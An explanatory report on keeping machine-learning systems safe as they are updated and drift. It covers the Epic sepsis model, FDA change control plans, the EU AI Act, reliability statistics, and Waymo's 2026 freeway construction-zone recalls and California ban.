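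Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the study team explains that Epic had used billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise about when sepsis began. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as an input. An order for antibiotics often means that a clinician already suspects an infection. The clinician learns little from a score that rises after the order, but that score counts as a successful prediction if the recorded onset of sepsis comes later.

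Other hospitals' results were closer to Michigan's than to Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUC of 0.65. Results differed greatly between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

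### The second version

Epic released version 2 in 2022. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk. The second combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can also fine-tune it on data from their own past patients.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and on every measure, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

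| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Threshold score | Specificity (patients without sepsis who got no alert) | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A score of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to a score of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that installs the update cannot copy another hospital's threshold.

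The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If these cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases at this threshold.

False alerts are still a burden, since staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 when it judged version 2 once per hospitalisation, but 0.62 when it judged each prediction separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Both AUCs are valid, but the second is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

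By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. The four health systems in the study switched their alerts to version 2 before measuring its performance. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

### Drift in a hospital

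A model can also get worse without an update. The share of its alerts that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common the disease is:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of patients who develop sepsis, Se is the sensitivity (the share of those patients who get an alert), and Sp is the specificity.

The Oregon figures were a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 88% and sepsis in 6.4% of encounters. At those rates, 640 of every 10,000 encounters involve sepsis, and 384 of those trigger an alert. Another 12% of the 9,360 encounters without sepsis also trigger one, which adds 1,123 false alerts. The PPV is therefore 384/1,507, or about 25%.

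Now suppose the hospital opens a walk-in emergency department whose patients are mostly less ill, and the sepsis rate halves to 3.2%. The model catches 192 of 320 cases and raises 1,162 false alerts, so the PPV falls to 14%. Staff used to see about three false alerts for every correct one and now see six, even though the model, its sensitivity and its specificity are unchanged. Total alerts fall by only 10%, so a dashboard that only counts alerts would barely show the change. Raising the threshold would remove some false alerts, but the model would also miss more cases.

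In practice, sensitivity and specificity change too. MetroHealth had the lowest sepsis rate of the four systems, but its alerts were correct more often than Michigan's because its specificity was much higher. If a hospital starts to accept more complex patients, its sepsis rate could rise while its specificity falls, and it would have to measure both to know the effect on its alerts.

Alerts can also change how staff behave. The 2026 study identified suspected infections from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert may prompt a doctor to place such orders, which then help to classify the patient as having sepsis and make the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the effect was small at these sites. This effect would matter more for retraining, because the next version would learn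 from records that the previous version had influenced.

### A plan that the FDA reviews before the changes exist

In the United States, the manufacturer of an authorised medical device generally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily be such a change. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a set of planned changes together with the original product, and the manufacturer can later release them without another submission.

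The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts of a plan set out in the December 2024 edition: a description of the modifications, a protocol for making them, and an impact assessment. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer must follow it exactly (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

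The description lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes may improve measured performance, allow new sources of input such as another make of scanner, or adapt the device to a group of patients within the population it already serves. They must not change the device's intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply each change, and whether all devices will receive the same version. Fine-tuning a sepsis model separately for each hospital would be a local adaptation, and the plan would have to explain which local conditions justify it.

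The FDA's guidance allows for devices that adapt continuously in use. The agency will consider automatic updates and suggests that manufacturers set firm limits on what these can change. Aviation regulators have so far kept to models that finish learning before approval.

### The protocol and the impact assessment

The modification protocol is the longest part, and it covers data, retraining, testing and release. The manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new cases and how it will keep the test cases away from the model's developers. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The manufacturer also states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of drift.

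The testing section contains the study design, the statistical methods and the results an update must achieve. Because the manufacturer fixes these criteria in advance, it cannot choose them to suit the results. The manufacturer must also check that the update hasn't harmed anything that was supposed to stay the same.

Each new version has to be compared with both the original device and the latest version. Suppose a model starts with a sensitivity of 90%, an update may lose at most 2 points, and each retraining loses 1.5. Every version would pass a comparison with the one before it, yet sensitivity would fall to 84% after four updates. A comparison with the original would reject the second update, because its sensitivity of 87% is 3 points below the original.

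If an update fails its tests for a reason connected with the plan, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the update. This matters because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. A model with a 2.5% chance of passing one test by luck has a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

The release section covers installation, revised instructions, messages to users and monitoring. It should also specify whether and when the manufacturer will return devices to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version would be hard to improvise during an emergency, particularly if hospitals are running different local versions.

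In the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with each change against the unmodified device and describes the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. It then considers how the changes interact and what their combined effect is. For example, supporting a cheaper camera and using a faster algorithm might each reduce accuracy by a small, acceptable amount, but together reduce it too much.

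### An intensive-care alarm, from proposal to release

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a set margin of the original's.

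The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 points. The manufacturer collects data as the protocol prescribes, retrains the model and tests it on 500 new episodes of instability. The model detects 445 of them, or 89%. The update fails because the 95% confidence interval runs from 86.3% to 91.7%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 87% limit. If the protocol had specified 2,000 episodes and the model had detected 1,780, the sensitivity would again be 89%, but the interval would run from 87.6% to 90.4% and the update would pass. The plan should therefore specify the number of test cases as well as the margin.

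If the false-alarm rate has also fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change in its quality system and releases the new version without needing a new submission.

In a second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before, but the manufacturer notices that it can now predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer must make a new submission before advertising this ability, because the plan did not include the claim or a method for testing it. Doctors would use an early warning differently from an alarm about instability that has already begun, and a missed or false prediction would have different consequences.

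### Changes that still need a new submission

The FDA's other examples show where the line falls.

| Device | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion analysis | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the stated minimum | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition at certain sites | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard |
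| Shoulder ultrasound | Better detection of abnormalities | A new claim of better performance in some of the children it serves |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

In the strictest example, the ventilator, the plan listed the change, but the manufacturer could not use the promised method for establishing the right answers, so the authorisation no longer covered the change. Changes to the plan itself usually need a new submission too. If the plan never mentioned a change, the manufacturer applies the ordinary rules on device modifications.

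The most common route to the US market is the 510(k), in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan approved in advance, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version in a later submission. This prevents manufacturers from relying on an update that the FDA has never examined.

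### Who checks the update

The FDA reviews the plan, and the manufacturer then judges its own results. When the manufacturer later submits a different change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates already made but does not intend to review their adequacy again. This saves time on routine retraining, but makes the authorisation only as reliable as the tests in the plan and the manufacturer's honesty in applying them.

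SMIRK's team passed a result that met the limit in its test report but not the stricter limit in its specification. Under an authorised plan, replacing the limit like this would be a deviation. A device that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA can have it seized if someone notices the discrepancy.

The FDA recommends that a device's public summary describe the planned changes, the test methods and the results required for release, leaving out trade secrets. When an update is released, the labelling should describe what changed, the supporting data and how the device now performs. A hospital could then compare the performance required for release with the performance reported, and both with its own records.

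For its second version, Epic changed the type of model, addressed the earlier problems with inputs and outcome definitions, and added local fine-tuning. Such a plan, if written in 2018, could have covered these changes only if Epic had already known what was wrong with the first version. These plans suit routine improvements better than the correction of mistakes nobody has found yet.

### What monitoring can find after release

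Conventional system monitoring misses most drift. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a model's performance can decline while measures such as processor and memory use remain normal. They also found that existing mechanisms tend to detect, document or govern separate parts of the lifecycle, and seldom connect a warning during operation to the people and records needed to act on it.

In medicine, it is hard to find out which outputs were wrong. A hospital can immediately compare this month's patients with last month's, but it learns only later whether a patient had sepsis, and the answer depends on how sepsis is defined. The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry lets practices compare AI results with radiologists' reports and with results from other sites. A sudden rise in disagreements at one site would be a useful sign of a problem, perhaps caused by a new scanner or a software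 update. Agreement is weaker evidence that the AI is right, because the radiologist may have seen its result before writing the report, and both may have missed the same tumour.

Many hospitals also have too few cases to check an update quickly. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 sepsis encounters in just over a year, so it would need more than a year to collect the 2,000 cases needed to check a fine-tuned model as precisely as in the intensive-care example. By then, there might be another version. A small hospital would need many years. Pooling results across hospitals is faster, but a pooled figure can be wrong for each hospital that contributed to it, as the four systems' different thresholds show.

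Subgroups are even smaller. Wong, Currey and colleagues checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance followed each group's underlying sepsis rate, with no major departures. This is reassuring for the four systems together, but reaching that result took more than 200,000 encounters.

The published evidence has arrived slowly. The Michigan study came three years after Epic released its first version, and the multicentre test of the second version came about four years after its release. Hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. A silent trial, in which the software produces scores that staff do not see, seems the most useful check for a hospital that does not yet depend on an older model. It lets the hospital find its local alert rate and threshold before the software affects any patient.

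### What a trial proves about the next version

Few medical AI products have evidence as strong as a large randomised trial. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of one such trial in *The Lancet*. It tested AI-supported mammography in about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard reading by two radiologists, without an increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

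Randomisation makes it unlikely that differences between the two groups of women explain the better detection. But the result comes from a particular combination of software, radiologists, mammography machines and patients. By the time researchers know how many cancers appeared between screenings, the manufacturer may well be selling a newer version of the software.

The manufacturer can run the new version on stored images from women whose later health is known, and compare it with the version from the trial. If the update lost half of the 6.7-point gain, the two versions would differ by about 7 cancers out of 200, which could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 1 in 100 women who attend screening have cancer, so even 200 cancers require images from more than 20,000 women. A manufacturer that tests on a few dozen cancers could lose much of the benefit shown in the trial without noticing.

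Tests on stored images also can't show how radiologists will respond to an update. If the new version marks more harmless spots, radiologists may begin to ignore its marks, including the correct ones. In the Swedish trial, the software's risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read an examination, so a shift in the scores could change how many radiologists read a woman's images, even if the software ranks the images just as well.

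Requiring a new trial of 106,000 women for every retraining would be unreasonable. For an update that keeps the same inputs and role, a large enough comparison on stored images, followed by monitoring in use, can show that much of the trial's evidence still applies. A version that replaces one of the radiologists, or serves a population with different machines and cancer rates, needs new evidence from clinical practice.

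### The European rules, and when they apply

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to planned changes. The company that places a high-risk system on the market (the provider) must first have it assessed for conformity with the Act. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

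The Act also has a specific rule for systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. Planned retraining of a frozen model should usually not need reassessment either, because the general definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not plan. The Act gives much less detail than the FDA's guidance on what a plan should contain, so a European manufacturer could sensibly use the American three-part structure.

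Providers of systems that keep learning must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later learning. A sepsis alert could create such a feedback loop if it prompts the orders that are later used to confirm it. After sale, providers of all high-risk systems must follow a written monitoring plan, collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life to check that the system still complies. The FDA's guidance instead recommends that the change plan include monitoring after an update.

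These high-risk obligations do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that oversee and assess compliance. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to the law firm CMS, the obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, medical AI in Europe remains subject to the existing law on medical devices.

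The rules for medical AI may also become narrower. The amending regulation lets the European Commission limit particular requirements of the Act where product law already provides equivalent protection. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the medical device rules and change the list that determines how the Act applies to products covered by other EU laws. A manufacturer planning updates for 2028 therefore cannot yet be sure which law will set the detailed requirements.

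The Act's high-risk rules apply to products already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. A manufacturer that sells a frozen model before August 2028 will therefore have a reason to leave it unchanged, even if drift has made an update desirable.

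## Waymo's safety case and the freeway ban

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, regularly updates the software in its cars, whereas a maker of medical devices may prefer to leave a model unchanged. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now operates in 15 American cities. Federal regulators do not review each version before release, so Waymo has to judge for itself whether a version is safe enough, using a safety case and twelve published criteria. California nevertheless barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones.

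### The top claim and three kinds of hazard

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case, whose top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Under ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". A low rate of harm supports the claim but does not prove it, because people may find some risks unacceptable even when the harm is rare.

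The claim covers the whole taxi service, including dispatch, roadside crews and the remote staff who can advise a car but do not drive it. Waymo divides the hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the design of the platform, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service hazards come from running a fleet, such as cargo coming loose or an intruder getting into a car.

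The same incident could have any of the three kinds of cause. A car might enter a closed lane because a lorry hides the cones from its sensors, because its software chooses a gap between cones over a sudden stop, or because nobody added a planned closure to its map.

Waymo classifies its behavioural tests by how severe the harm could be, whether the car starts the conflict or responds to someone else's mistake, and whether the system is working normally or with a fault. It also distinguishes between obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts and avoiding collisions, and between measures for judging single events and measures that only give totals. The safety case has to show that the tests cover this whole range well enough.

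SMIRK's developers published their entire safety case, but Waymo has published only its approach to building one. Favarò and colleagues call their work a methods paper, "not a results paper". Outsiders can therefore see how the argument is built but cannot examine its evidence.

### Twelve criteria for a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria that Waymo applies to each candidate release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company does the same analysis before it enters a brand new area or introduces a new type of vehicle.

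| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | The causes of each hazard, and whether mitigations bring them within a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and how bad the result would be |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that have not |
| Collision avoidance testing | Performance in conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
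| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios, and per mile or per encounter in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
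| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, ranked by the worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", each with a deadline for resolving it |
| Field safety | Problems in daily service, and whether to suspend all or part of it |

Some of these criteria measure how the car performs, and others measure whether people have finished a process properly. Each method has an owner, who reports to a steering committee of senior leaders. A Safety Board then approves the release, rejects it, or approves it with restrictions, such as excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's mileage or allowing fewer miles in one city than in another. The cars receive the new version in phases, so that Waymo can compare its behaviour with the predictions before the whole fleet has it.

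The board weighs the twelve results by judgement rather than with a formula because, according to Favarò and colleagues, risks from such different sources can't currently be added up. One failing indicator seldom decides the matter, although single events have blocked releases. Using judgement is reasonable with such mixed evidence. But the paper gives no numerical targets, so outsiders can't check the board's decision, and two companies could apply the same twelve criteria to the same car and reach opposite decisions.

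To reduce confirmation bias, a separate team writes the safety case and an internal reviewer checks it. They all work for Waymo, so the arrangement only partly answers Leveson's objection that people who write safety cases look for favourable evidence.

Collision avoidance testing on this list covers conflicts that other road users start. This matters for the events of 2026 because a car that drives into a construction zone starts the conflict itself. Waymo has to catch that kind of mistake through its criteria for traffic rules, high-severity situations and field safety.

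### How many miles show that failures are rare

The worst collisions are so rare that predicting their rate takes an enormous amount of driving. Suppose failures happen independently, at a constant rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without one is

P(no failures) = e^(−rn)

If the true rate were r or higher, a clean record would have at most this probability. Setting it to 5% gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

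n ≈ 3/r

After that many miles without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below r. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the US rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to do that.

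If one person dies during the trial, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the requirement rises to 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count k is roughly 1.96/√k. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had described the general problem in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it this chance of surviving another s hours:

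P = t / (t + s)

For s = t, the chance is 50%, so a long clean record is only weak evidence about an equally long future. For the most critical aircraft functions, where the usual target is one failure in a billion hours, the required test would last about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing alone could not support such claims, and they doubted that adding other kinds of evidence would be enough.

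Road deaths are a less extreme case. At 25 mph, the death rate per hour for human drivers is about 270 times the aircraft target, and a fleet of several thousand cars can drive the necessary miles within a few years. But it has to drive them in traffic, which exposes the public to the risk while the company is still measuring it.

### Adding what engineers already know

RAND's calculation uses only the miles driven. A company that has analysed hazards, tested software and corrected bugs has some reason to expect a low failure rate before the first trip. Bayesian statistics can account for this through a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. But nobody can honestly specify the whole distribution, and an optimistic choice can determine the result in advance.

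Researchers at City, University of London, including Littlewood and Strigini, developed conservative Bayesian methods to avoid this. The assessor states only a partial belief, for instance a probability θ that the rate is no higher than some very good value ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the one least favourable to the claim. For the claim that the rate is at most r, that prior puts θ exactly at ε and all the rest just above r. After n miles without a failure, the result is

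confidence = θ / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−(r − ε)n))

Take r as the human death rate in RAND's calculation and ε as a tenth of it.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Miles without a death for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 76 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 10% | 524 million |

Good engineering evidence can thus replace most of the driving, while a sceptic needs almost twice RAND's mileage. The method lets both people argue explicitly about θ, but it doesn't determine what θ should be. For Waymo, θ would have to come from the safety case, whose evidence outsiders can't see.

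### The crash record

In September 2026, Waymo claimed that its cars were involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Interpreting such a figure requires knowing how Waymo makes the comparison. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo describe the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025).

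They counted crashes in the reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo supplied the mileage through January 2025. For the human benchmark, they used crash records matched to the same places, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's rate of injury crashes at junctions was 96% lower than the human benchmark, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

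The figures for serious injuries are less precise. Waymo's cars had 2 crashes in which someone apparently suffered a serious injury or died, 85% fewer than the 13 or so expected for human drivers. But a count of 2 is consistent with a long-run average from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction could be between about 44% and 98%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. In Waymo's later figures, which cover 127 million miles to September 2025, the reduction is 91%.

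These results are good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets where the cars drive. They can't yet support a similar claim about deaths, because at the national rate 127 million miles of human driving would lead to only about 1.4 deaths.

The choice of benchmark also affects the result. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful person in a modern car would be harder to beat. Waymo's collision avoidance tests use a stricter benchmark, a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. The average is still relevant for public health, because robotaxi trips replace some trips by people who drive badly.

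Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the drafting of the safety-case standard UL 4600, and William Widen, a law professor, raise a different objection in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They argue that to be safe, a driverless car must not only reduce overall risk but also obey the law, stay within its operational limits and avoid shifting risk onto particular groups of people.

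### What an update does to earlier miles

The 56.7 million miles that Kusano and colleagues analyzed were driven by many versions of the software. Strictly, the formulas above apply to a single unchanging system, so the mileage count would restart at zero with each new version.

Evidence on serious injuries could be collected anew for each software version. The benchmark of 13 crashes in 56.7 million miles is about 0.23 per million, so a version would need about 3/0.23, or 13 million, miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it is better than human drivers. A large fleet could drive that far before the next major release, but not the 275 million miles needed for deaths, so a claim about deaths also has to rely on evidence from earlier versions.

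This requires an argument that the update did no harm. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version's failure rate is below the limit, and 99% confident that the update did not raise it. In the worst case the two doubts add up, which leaves 94% confidence in the new version. After ten such updates without new evidence, confidence could fall to 85%. Miles driven by the new versions can restore it, but the assessor first has to justify the 99% figure.

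Waymo combines tests of the new version with data from earlier releases that it considers still relevant. For example, engineers can replay old collisions and near misses in simulation with the new software in control. Favarò and colleagues say that how heavily they rely on each source depends partly on how much the system has changed. However, the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effects. Adjusting the priority of one road hazard over another may take little code but still alter what the car does whenever both are present.

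A phased release helps limit the damage. If the first few hundred cars drive a combined 250,000 miles without a particular failure, Waymo can be 95% confident that it happens less than once in about 83,000 miles. Rarer failures will usually appear only after more of the fleet has the update.

Earlier miles are also weak evidence of safety on a new type of road. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so nearly all the driving behind the 2025 comparison was on ordinary streets. Freeways have higher speeds and fewer of the junctions where Waymo's advantage was greatest. They also have lane closures where people work on foot a few feet from traffic.

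### A flooded road and closed ramps

Waymo's first recall of 2026 followed an incident on a flooded road. In the United States, a recall can consist entirely of a software change or a restriction on use. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to floodwater that it could not cross. The car's sensors detected water that might be too deep, and the car slowed down, but it then made the wrong decision and drove on.

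On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operating conditions. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, the Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing the final remedy.

By then Waymo also had a problem with freeway construction zones. The amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that in Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company introduced operational measures to improve how the fleet recognised and responded to closures.

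On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who described cones, huge trucks and police sirens, and had "felt utterly helpless". The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles, all capable of driving on freeways without a driver.

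In the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. The amended version of 2 July gave details. The new software recognised construction zones better and prioritised them more appropriately over other freeway hazards. It also slowed the car when the car might be in such a zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo had also changed its operations so that remote staff could give more help to a car that had entered a zone.

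Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and started to resume freeway operations on 25 June. All driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June. Public reports of the return came a month later, with Holt's (2026) *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* on 29 July.

### The autumn incidents and the ban

The incidents started again in the autumn. Rivers, citing the new recall documents, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or injury.

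California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) pointed to two events. Three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 event to 5 November, citing a spokesperson, but it is probably the same event that the recall documents list as three incidents on 9 November.

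The DMV's order took effect on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). The department stressed that this had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May. Before the cars may return to freeways, Waymo must provide enough evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

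The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the national pause came days after the DMV's finding. In May, by contrast, Waymo's own committee had acted the day after the incursions. The eight incidents in little over five weeks that autumn raise the question of why Waymo had not stopped freeway driving before 9 November.

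On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerned closed freeway lanes and still had no remedy by the end of the month, so Waymo kept the cars off freeways. The second concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had already finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

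### A low crash rate and an imminent hazard

Waymo's crash figures and the DMV's finding can both be right. The crash rate is an average over every mile, most of them nowhere near a construction zone, while the DMV had to decide what was likely to happen the next time a car came to a closed lane.

Invented figures can show how little the second question affects the first. Suppose a fleet drives 25 million miles, over which human drivers would have 5 serious crashes. If the fleet has 95% fewer, it can expect 0.25. Now add ten entries into construction zones, each with a 1% chance of seriously injuring or killing a worker. These add 0.1 to the expected total, making it 0.35, which is still 93% fewer than for human drivers. A company that looked only at the average would hardly notice the problem, but a known defect would be endangering road workers who are not customers of the service.

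Waymo emphasised that the incidents had caused no collisions. That is reassuring, but eleven incidents are a small sample. If each had an independent probability p of ending in a collision, the chance of eleven without one would be (1 − p)^11, which stays above 5% for any p up to about 24%. The sample is effectively smaller because three of the incidents happened on the same day.

This clustering is itself a problem. Five cars made the mistake on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Human drivers make mistakes more or less separately, but cars with the same software share its faults. Such common-mode failures also weaken the mileage calculations, which assume that failures are independent.

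The ban could increase injuries if passengers switch to more dangerous human drivers. People also drive into construction zones, and without knowing how often they do so, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars are worse. This is a serious argument against the ban, but most of the evidence for Waymo's safety advantage comes from roads other than freeways. The benefit that California gave up was therefore uncertain, whereas the incursions were documented and had continued after a fix.

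The ban is also consistent with Waymo's own method. Favarò and colleagues say that a safety determination needs both average rates and the assessment of single events. Their field safety criterion allows for suspending the service even when the overall numbers are good. Both sides could therefore accept the crash figures and still conclude that freeway driving should stop. Based on the published facts, the DMV's decision seems justified as a temporary measure.

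### What it takes to verify a fix

Waymo twice thought it had dealt with freeway closures in 2026, first with operational measures in April and then with new software in June. Its cars had failed in different ways, passing closure signs on ramps in Phoenix and driving between cones from the neighbouring lane in the Bay Area. A fix that works on every recorded incident can still fail when signs, cones and police cars are arranged differently.

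Diagnosis was probably part of the difficulty. In the June report, Waymo attributed the May incursions to giving other hazards too much priority "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first fault requires a change to how the car makes decisions, and the second requires better perception. The update addressed both, but a developer who can't tell which fault caused which incident will struggle to show that either has been fixed.

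Tests of the fix should count encounters with closures rather than miles, because a car can drive thousands of miles without encountering one. By the rule of three, showing that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes takes about 3,000 encounters without a mistake. The closures should differ from one another, because passing the same one 3,000 times proves little about how the car will handle others.

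Confirming a fix by waiting for an incident-free period on the road would be slow. The eleven incidents occurred over 40 days, or about one every 3.6 days. To be 95% confident that a new fix had cut this rate by 90%, Waymo would need about 109 days without an incident, at the same amount of freeway driving. In June, it started to resume freeway operations 9 days after it began installing the update.

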